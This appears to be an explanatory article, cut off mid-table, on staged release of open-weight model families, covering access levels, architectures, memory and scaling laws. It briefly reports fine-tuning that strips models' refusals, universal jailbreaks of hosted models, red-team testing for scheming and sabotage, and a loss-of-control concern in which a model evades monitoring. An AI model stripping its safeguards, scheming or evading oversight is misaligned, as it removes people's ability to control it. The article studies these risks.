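# Staged release of open-weight model families under safety evaluation

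## Open weights, model families and the ways a release can be staged

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Developers usually publish such models in families, whose members differ in size or use but share a name and most of their training recipe. Each new round of a family is called a generation. Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, with a decision before each step. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 this way in 2019. The practice matters more now that open-weight models have come close in capability to closed ones, whose weights stay on the developer's own servers.

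How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the leading closed models less than one year ahead on prominent benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and download models, later gave a lag of two to five months on some benchmarks, according to *Hugging Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news item on the site's autumn report. Benchmarks are a narrow basis for comparison, but both figures suggest that an ability found only in the best closed models today could be in a downloadable model within a year.

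### What weights are and what a copy allows

A language model is a very large network of simple calculations that reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its weights are the numbers that determine the result of each calculation. Training adjusts the weights, which then hold what the model has learned. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, stored in a file of several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Anyone with that file and the hardware to run it can use the model without further help from the developer.

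The simplest use of a copy is to run it privately. A hospital, for example, can keep patient records inside its own network instead of sending them to another company. The holder can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of a particular task. With a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, this can take hours on one high-end graphics processor.

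The same technique can remove refusals. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, according to the literature survey in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The survey also cites Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. A user may therefore damage the safeguards without meaning to.

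Holders can also merge models by combining their weights, compress a model to fit a smaller machine, and share the result. People have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, 凤凰网 reports. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of published models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures. Low download counts limit the reach of accidental flaws but do little against deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a model without refusals needs only one working copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

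### Open weights, open source and API access

Most people reach a closed model through an application or an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. API customers see the model's answers but not its weights. Bengio and colleagues place these arrangements on a seven-level scale. The examples below are theirs, except OLMo, which AI Central gives as an example of a fully open model.

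| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding its weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
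| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Study and run the training code too, within licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | OLMo (AI2) |

A downloadable model is not necessarily "open source", though news reports often call it that. An outsider who has the weights but not the training data and code cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium is unusual in having published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

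Licences vary as well. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) notes that Mistral Medium 3.5 has downloadable weights and a licence with a revenue carve-out. Such terms matter to a company's lawyers but are weak protection against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. For a safety decision, the important dividing line in the table is the one above "open-weight", where the weights leave the developer's control.

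### Why a family has several members

Developers publish several sizes because users have different machines. A small model can run on a phone, while the largest need a cluster of expensive processors. 华尔街见闻 reports that among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those above 100 billion for 1%. These figures probably overstate the difference in actual use, because one automated system can download the same small model many times.

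Alibaba's Qwen covers the whole range of model sizes, whereas Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu have concentrated on large models. Hugging Face attributes this focus to better compression tools, which now bring large models to local devices sooner and so reduce a laboratory's need to begin with small ones.

Many recent models have two relevant sizes because they use a mixture of experts, an architecture in which each token passes through only part of the network. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters and activates 32 billion of them for each token, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. The total determines how much memory a user needs, and the active number largely determines how much computation each token takes.

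A family may also contain two versions of the same size. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, produces a base model from a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Moonshot published both versions of K2. Kimi-K2-Base is for researchers who want full control over fine-tuning, and Kimi-K2-Instruct is for chat and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with software tools.

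The difference matters for safety because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, as Casper and colleagues explain. Refusal training mainly affects whether a model will use that knowledge. A developer that publishes the base model has therefore already released a version without refusal training, and testing only the chat version would not show how that version behaves.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

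In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's August 2025 release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have reversed. People download that model from Hugging Face over three million times a month.

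Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but this does not remove copies on private disks or other sites. A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Holding weights back too long is much easier to correct, because the developer can publish them the next day. This difference is the main reason to release in stages.

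Publishing the weights also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, check who its customers are and ban accounts. These controls run on the company's servers and are not released with the weights. A developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but users can leave it off, so estimates of what a determined attacker could do should not take it into account. Such filters are still worth releasing because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other companies something to build into products, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

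Closed access doesn't guarantee safety, because hosted safeguards also fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably defeat a model's refusals, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The advantage of closed access is that the company can patch the model once it learns of the problem.

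### Staging by size, by form of access and by group

A developer that stages by size publishes the smaller members of a family first. Smaller models are usually less capable, so an early mistake should do less harm. Özcan and colleagues accept size as a rough proxy for capability and risk but note that it is no longer a perfect one. A small model may also lack the ability that would make a larger one dangerous, in which case months of harmless use are little evidence that the larger model is safe. Developers do not always release sizes in order. Meta published Llama 2 in 2023 without its 34-billion-parameter version but with a larger one.

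Staging by form of access usually means offering a model through an API first and publishing the weights later. During the hosted period, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, adjust the safeguards and still change its mind about releasing the weights. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A fixed date is convenient for customers, but it weakens the safety value of the hosted period, which can inform the release decision only if the developer is willing to miss the date.

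A developer can also widen access one group of users at a time, beginning with testers it has vetted. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the American company Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to its open-weight model Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI covered cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Such testing is a form of red teaming, a deliberate attempt to draw harmful behaviour from a model. Early access can also give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before everyone has the model.

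A developer can combine these methods. Thinking Machines proposes monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as intermediate stages. At each step, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It acknowledges that defenders need capable models to prepare, but that wider access always adds people who might misuse them. The rule is sensible, but the developer would judge its own evidence while having a commercial interest in the result.

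### Why developers open weights, and what people fear

The best-supported argument for open weights is that they make research possible. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few universities or small companies could study one without published weights. DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier, the highest capability any existing model has shown. Outsiders can also look for flaws that the developer missed, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. Other groups adapt open-weight models for uses with little commercial market, such as minority languages.

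Competition is another reason. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and competition between hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Developers also benefit, because wide adoption makes their models the base on which others build. The chip companies NVIDIA and AMD also publish many of their models to show off their hardware.

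Users also gain privacy and independence. On 12 June 2026 a United States export order required Anthropic to stop serving its Claude Fable 5 model to foreign nationals. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so the model became unavailable to everyone, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese article on Mozilla's report. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have lost access. Some advocates also see a broader political benefit, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights.

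One fear is that open-weight models could be used for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Defenders could use a downloadable model with similar abilities to repair their software, but attackers could use it against everyone who had not yet done so, and it is uncertain which side would benefit more. Biology presents a similar problem, since knowledge that helps to develop a treatment may also help to make a weapon.

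A more speculative concern is loss of control, where a model acts against its operators' intentions or evades monitoring. Developers who build on an open-weight model inherit any such tendency, and no central host can correct every copy.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread case of catastrophic misuse by July 2025, but they rightly warned against treating that absence as proof of safety, since the models keep improving.

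Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If equally capable weights are already public, withholding another set protects very little. The main objection, from Bengio and colleagues, is that many releases that each add a small, acceptable amount of risk can together add a great deal. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to support limiting open weights at that point. It advised preparing to track the risks and to step in if stronger models made that necessary. Its conclusion was about the models of 2024 and cannot settle whether a much stronger one should be released. The argument for publication is strong when a model is well behind those already available to download, and weakest when its release would advance the open-weight frontier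 in a dangerous field.

### The order of the decisions

The decision to publish comes late, and earlier choices limit it. A developer that takes safety into account from the start would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Choose the training data, architecture and sizes of the new generation.
2. Estimate how much more capable the models will be, and how much of the gain will come from additional data.
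3. Set the release threshold, the condition a model must meet before its weights go out. DeepSeek published a framework with such conditions in December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Setting the threshold before the results arrive makes it harder to bend.
4. Decide what hazardous material to remove from the training data. A mistake here may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, when the remedy could be to train the model again.
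5. Test each model in the form that a downloader could make of it. This includes malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that others could achieve.
6. Decide whether to publish, delay, alter or withhold each model, size by size.
7. Widen access in steps, and prepare for the problems that appear after the weights are public.

Governments, customers and independent researchers can then judge the decision, provided the developer has disclosed its threshold and its test results.

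## Choosing the data, architecture and sizes of a new generation

A developer planning a new generation usually begins with its computing budget. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, is roughly six times the active parameters times the training tokens. By this rule, Meta's largest Llama 1 model, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³. With a fixed budget, a developer who adds parameters must train on fewer tokens. The number of parameters also determines what hardware users need.

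### Compute, hardware and the set of sizes

Choosing a model's size to minimize training compute can produce a model that takes a lot of compute to run. Earlier research on scaling laws, which predict performance from model size and data, recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after one trillion tokens, so they trained small models for longer than the earlier research recommended. The developer does the extra training once, and the smaller model then takes less compute each time someone runs it.

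Llama 1 came in sizes of roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (abbreviated 7B, 13B and so on). The 13B model ran on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), yet outperformed the 175B GPT-3 on most benchmarks. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of a 7B model need about 14 GB of memory and those of a 70B model about 140 GB. Meta hosted its largest Llama 2 models on a server with eight A100 GPUs of 80 GB each. A developer can start from machines like these and choose model sizes that fit them.

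Small models add little to the compute needed to pretrain a model family. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 3.3 million GPU-hours for pretraining the whole family, of which the 7B and 13B models together took 17% and the 70B model 52%. But every extra size also needs post-training and safety testing, and Meta held back the 34B model because it lacked time for sufficient red-teaming.

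Some recent families cover a much wider range. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, lists six models from 0.9B to 375B parameters. The smallest is for phones with little memory. Its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can read and write, has 64,256 entries, compared with 250,624 in the larger models. A model stores a row of parameters for each entry, so the larger vocabulary would take up a considerable share of the smallest model's parameters.

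Three of the other K2-Horizon models (3.7B, 7B and 32B) are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Their developers copied the number of layers, the width and the attention layout from Alibaba's 4B, 8B and 32B Qwen3 models. Reusing an established design requires fewer experiments and helps users estimate the hardware they will need.

### Token count and data mix

Meta described Llama 2 as having 40% more training data than Llama 1. The figure fits only the larger models, which went from 1.4 to 2.0 trillion tokens, an increase of 43%. The 7B and 13B models of Llama 1 were trained on 1.0 trillion tokens, so the training data doubled at those sizes.

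| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | Training tokens (trillions) | Increase | Context (tokens) | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B → 7B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 100% | 2,048 → 4,096 | Multi-head in both |
| 13B → 13B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 100% | 2,048 → 4,096 | Multi-head in both |
| 33B → 34B (unreleased) | 1.4 → 2.0 | 43% | 2,048 → 4,096 | Multi-head → grouped-query |
| 65B → 70B | 1.4 → 2.0 | 43% | 2,048 → 4,096 | Multi-head → grouped-query |

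On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the 7B model improved from 35.1 to 45.3 and the largest from 63.4 to 68.9. The 7B model, whose training data had doubled, gained more, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the amount of data alone, because weaker models have more room to improve and Meta had also changed the data mix, the data cleaning and the context length.

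The data mix is the share of training that comes from each kind of text. For Llama 1, 67% came from English web pages in the Common Crawl archive and 15% from C4, a cleaned web collection. Code, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5% and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. A developer can repeat a small source or use only part of a large one. In the 1.4-trillion-token runs, Meta went through Wikipedia about two and a half times but used only 64% of the available code.

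These proportions affect what a model knows. Llama 1's 65B model trailed the closed models Chinchilla and PaLM on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues gave a possible explanation: the model was trained on only 177 GB of books and papers, while its competitors were trained on up to 2 TB of books.

For Llama 2, Meta cleaned the data more thoroughly, removed some sites with a lot of personal information and gave extra weight to the most factual sources. It described the result only as a new mix of publicly available data, without the list of sources and proportions it had given for Llama 1. Outsiders therefore have much less information about what Llama 2 might have learned. A developer that wants to keep hazardous material out of a model must also decide to do so before pretraining starts.

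DeepSeek's recent data choices reflect the move towards longer and more practical tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens that builds on the V3 data. The company filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages, expanded its multilingual data and prioritized long documents such as scientific papers. It added examples of agentic work late in pretraining to improve coding.

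### Grouped-query attention

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. It also computes a query for the current token, compares it with the earlier keys, and takes a weighted mix of the matching values. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

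The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software keeps them in memory instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache, and its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and 64 query heads, with 128 numbers per head. In ordinary multi-head attention, each query head has its own key-value head. The key-value cache for a conversation of 4,096 tokens in 16-bit numbers would then need 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 10.7 GB. The first 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. Llama 2 70B instead uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head. It has 8 key-value heads instead of 64, which reduces the cache to about 1.3 GB.

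The memory saving matters most to a company that serves many people at once. On Meta's eight-GPU server, the weights of the 70B model take up 140 GB of the 640 GB. If all the rest were free for caches, the server could hold about 46 full-length conversations with multi-head attention, or about 370 with the grouped version. In Meta's tests on 30B models with contexts of about 2,000 tokens, the multi-head version ran out of memory at 128 simultaneous sequences, while the grouped version kept running.

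Sharing keys and values makes a model faster, with only a small measured loss in quality. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted an existing Google model, T5 XXL, by averaging the key-value heads in each group and then training the model for another 5% of its original steps. The time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. With multi-query attention, in which all queries share a single key-value head, the time was 0.24 seconds and the score 46.6.

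Ainslie and colleagues did not train a grouped-query model from scratch, and they used T5, which has a different structure from most chat models. Meta's own experiment was more relevant to its decision. Meta trained 30B models with each type of attention on 150 billion tokens, adjusting other layers to keep their total sizes similar. The grouped-query model did about as well as the multi-head model on most tasks, and better on average than the multi-query model.

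Meta used grouped-query attention only in the 34B and 70B models because the key-value cache had become a bottleneck at those sizes. A 7B model with the Llama 1 layout needs about 2.1 GB of cache at 4,096 tokens, which is manageable beside 14 GB of weights. The number of GPUs also influenced the choice, since eight key-value heads can be split across eight GPUs, one on each. A single shared head would have to be copied to every GPU, so it would take as much memory as eight separate heads.

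Longer contexts have since made the cache a problem for small models as well. At 131,072 tokens, the same 7B layout would need about 69 GB of cache, almost five times as much memory as its weights. The K2-Horizon series, which includes a model for phones, uses grouped-query attention.

### Context length and post-training

The context length is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. To test whether doubling it from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens was worthwhile, Meta trained two otherwise identical models on 150 billion tokens each. The model with the longer context did better on long documents and about as well on general tasks. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, it scored 17.26, compared with 0.21 for the other model.

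Doubling the context length also doubles the cache for a full conversation, so a developer has to choose context length and attention design together. Even with grouped-query attention, the Llama 2 70B layout would need about 330 GB of cache for a single conversation of one million tokens, so developers who wanted contexts that long had to change the attention design again.

Post-training is the last large design choice. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta hired people to write example answers and stopped at 27,540 because it had found that a small, carefully written set worked better than millions of examples from elsewhere. It also collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons between pairs of answers and used them to train the model to give the kind of answers people preferred.

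DeepSeek uses a more elaborate procedure for V4. It first trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction following, then trains one general model to match their outputs, a method called distillation. Post-training leaves the size and architecture unchanged, so a developer can repeat or extend it without a new pretraining run.

### Total parameters, active parameters and memory

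Most of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts still have to be in memory, because the router may pick them for the next token.

A developer can add experts without adding much computation, because the number of experts picked can stay the same. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 256 selectable experts, up from 192 in the previous generation. This increased the model's total size, but the active parameters stayed at 33 billion.

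Memory also depends on how precisely each parameter is stored. A 4-bit number takes half a byte, a quarter of the 16-bit size. The table gives approximate figures for the weights alone, and a user also needs room for the cache. Actual 4-bit files are somewhat larger because developers keep some parts of the model at higher precision.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
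|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | All | 1.8 GB | 0.45 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | All | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | All | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 568 GB | 142 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2 TB | 500 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.2 TB | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

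Users have long compressed models to 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. Moonshot and DeepSeek now adjust their models to low-precision numbers during post-training, a method called quantization-aware training. Moonshot applied it to Kimi K3's weights and DeepSeek to V4's experts. Users can download these models already compressed.

### From Kimi K2 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A year later, Kimi K3 had nearly three times as many total parameters and more than three times as many active ones. For every token, K3 uses the same two shared experts plus 16 selected from another 896. It accepts images and video and has a context of one million tokens, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*.

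The main change for long contexts is Kimi Delta Attention. An ordinary attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its cache grows with the context. A Kimi Delta layer has a memory of fixed size. For each new token, it looks up the value already stored for the token's key and adds only the difference between that and the new value. Older information gradually fades, at different rates in different parts of the memory.

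A fixed-size memory cannot keep everything, so K3 combines 69 of these layers with 24 full-attention layers that can attend to every earlier token. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists the full-attention layers at every fourth position and at the end. Only about a quarter of K3's layers therefore have a cache that grows with the text.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model, provides some outside evidence for the design. It reports that in tests on models with 5–15B parameters, the design improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points over Gated DeltaNet, a similar method. None of the tested models was close to K3's size.

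In its launch post, Kimi estimates that K3 has about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of K2, meaning that it gets more capability from the same compute. The estimate covers the new architecture, the data and the training methods together. If the estimate is roughly right, comparing the two models' training compute would understate the difference in their capability. A safety threshold based on compute alone would have the same weakness.

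K3.1 Pro followed in October 2026. In a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot described it as an upgraded K3 with much more computing in post-training. Metro Libre's Spanish-language report on the release of the weights, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives total and active parameter counts about the same as K3's.

K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, up from about 56% for K3. Moonshot removed cyber-related training data, which lowered the model's cyber ability. The released model scored 81% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

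### From DeepSeek V3 to V4

DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of V3, has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion. DeepSeek replaced this single size with two, V4-Pro, which is more than twice as large as V3.2, and V4-Flash, which is less than half as large. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter as many as V4-Pro's.

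V4 keeps V3's approach to experts but has new attention layers, which alternate between two kinds of compression:

- Compressed Sparse Attention combines the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A small component called an indexer then selects the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro, and the model reads only those.
- Heavily Compressed Attention combines every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of them. A text of one million tokens becomes about 8,000 entries.

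Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because the exact wording of nearby text often matters. DeepSeek estimates that at one million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. For V4-Flash the figures are 10% and 7%. The company adapted the models to long texts mostly gradually, starting with sequences of 4,000 tokens and extending them to 16,000, 64,000 and then one million.

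New architectures can go wrong in the middle of an expensive run. DeepSeek had repeated loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Returning to an earlier copy of the model helped only temporarily. The company eventually controlled the spikes by limiting extreme values and using slightly older parameters to choose the experts, but it says it does not fully understand why these measures work. A.X K2's developers also accepted about 5% slower training for greater stability.

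In DeepSeek's own tests of the base models, the smaller V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most benchmarks with less than half the parameters. It scored 68.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 65.5 for V3.2 and 73.5 for V4-Pro. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

Its next model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), rearranges the network again to shrink the cache and make long agentic tasks cheaper to run.

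### How design choices change release risk

Total size has the most direct effect on who can run a model privately. A 0.9B model fits on a phone. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports running V4-Flash on two B200 GPUs, which a small company or a university group could afford. For K3, Hugging Face lists a Dell server with NVIDIA's B300 processors as the compatible machine. Most individuals could not buy such a server, but they could rent one or use a company that hosts the model.

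Existing software may not support a new architecture. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot worked with hosting companies before it released K3's weights, and that it published parts of its own infrastructure alongside them, including attention code and tools for running agents at scale. This helps ordinary users, but it also shortens the time before others can misuse the model. Cheaper long contexts similarly help both groups, because they reduce the cost of any long task, including a long attempt to break into a computer system.

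Fine-tuning normally takes far more memory than running a model, because the software must store extra values for every weight it changes. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) explains that QLoRA, a version of the LoRA technique, avoids storing most of these values and also keeps the frozen model in 4-bit form. In that form, the weights of Llama 2 70B take about 35 GB and fit on one A100, while those of K3 take about 1.4 TB and would need at least 18 A100s.

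The computation needed, however, grows much less than the memory. K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but only about 1.5 times as many active parameters, so training it on the same number of tokens takes about 50% more computation. Removing Llama 2-Chat 70B's safety training cost under $200. That figure does not translate directly to K3, but fine-tuning K3 is more feasible than its 2.8 trillion total parameters suggest. The main barrier is access to enough GPUs at once, and a well-funded group can rent them.

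If more post-training made K3.1 Pro considerably better at coding than K3, another organisation with K3's weights and enough computing power could try the same in a dangerous field. A developer should therefore judge a large base model partly by the capabilities that further training could add.

A family's sizes need separate tests when they differ in ways that could affect safety. It makes sense to test the largest model first, because it usually knows the most. On a test of short factual questions, for example, V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2 and V4-Flash's scored 30.1. If the largest model stays well below the release threshold even after malicious fine-tuning, and the smaller models have the same data and post-training, lighter tests of dangerous capabilities may be enough for the smaller ones. If the largest model comes close to the threshold or crosses it, each smaller size needs its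 own full test.

A model's small size is less reassuring when the danger comes from its ability to reason. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given more computing time, though it still trails on the hardest agentic tasks. Testers should give a small model that extra time, as a determined user would. They should also not exempt models below a fixed parameter count, since V4-Flash is smaller than V3.2 but more capable.

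Developers need to test refusals at every model size, because each model goes through its own post-training and may respond differently to the same request. They also need to test refusals in a 4-bit version if they ran safety tests only on the 16-bit one.

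## How much of each gain comes from more training data

A developer can estimate part of a new generation's improvement before paying for the full training run, usually with a scaling law, which predicts the model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If loss falls by 0.03, the model typically gives the correct token about 3% more probability.

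### The scaling law of 2022

Early scaling laws favoured larger models over more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

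L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A / N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets the scale of this term, and the exponent a determines how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
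- B / D^b is the extra loss from limited data, with B and b playing the same roles.

The rule for the training compute budget is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. N counts only active parameters here, although Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to dense models.

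As training compute grows, loss is lowest when model size and training data increase in roughly equal proportion. With ten times more compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and train on about 3.2 times more data, which keeps the ratio at roughly 20 tokens per parameter at any budget. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the older Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new balance was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for models the size of Google's 540B PaLM.

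### One example, two sets of constants

The constants in the 2022 formula were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart, fitted the same formula again and got different results. One of the original researchers confirmed that the main reason was that the software searching for the best constants had stopped too early. Rounding in the printed values also made the fit worse.

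| Constants | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

Suppose a developer has a 7B model trained on one trillion tokens and has about twice as much compute for its next training run. It could train the same model on two trillion tokens or a 13B model on the original trillion.

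With the 2022 constants, the data term at one trillion tokens is 410.7 / (10^12)^0.28, or about 0.179. At two trillion tokens it falls to 0.148, a gain of 0.032 before rounding. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the term falls from 0.085 to 0.066, a gain of only 0.019. The size term changes by 0.035 with either set of constants.

| Model | Training compute | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 re-fit |
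|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 2.052 | 2.084 |
| 7B, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.020 | 2.065 |
| 13B, 1 trillion tokens | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.017 | 2.049 |

With the 2022 constants, the two options are almost equally good. With the re-fit, the larger model gains nearly twice as much for slightly less compute, as expected at 143 tokens per parameter, already far above 20. Under the re-fit, the 7B model also has little left to gain from data alone. After two trillion tokens, even unlimited new text would lower its loss by at most 0.066.

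Meta's Llama 1 7B, Llama 1 13B and Llama 2 7B models match the example. The scores below come from Touvron and colleagues' Llama 2 report. The last column shows Llama 2 7B's gain over Llama 1 7B as a share of Llama 1 13B's gain over that same model.

| Benchmark group | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 1 13B | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
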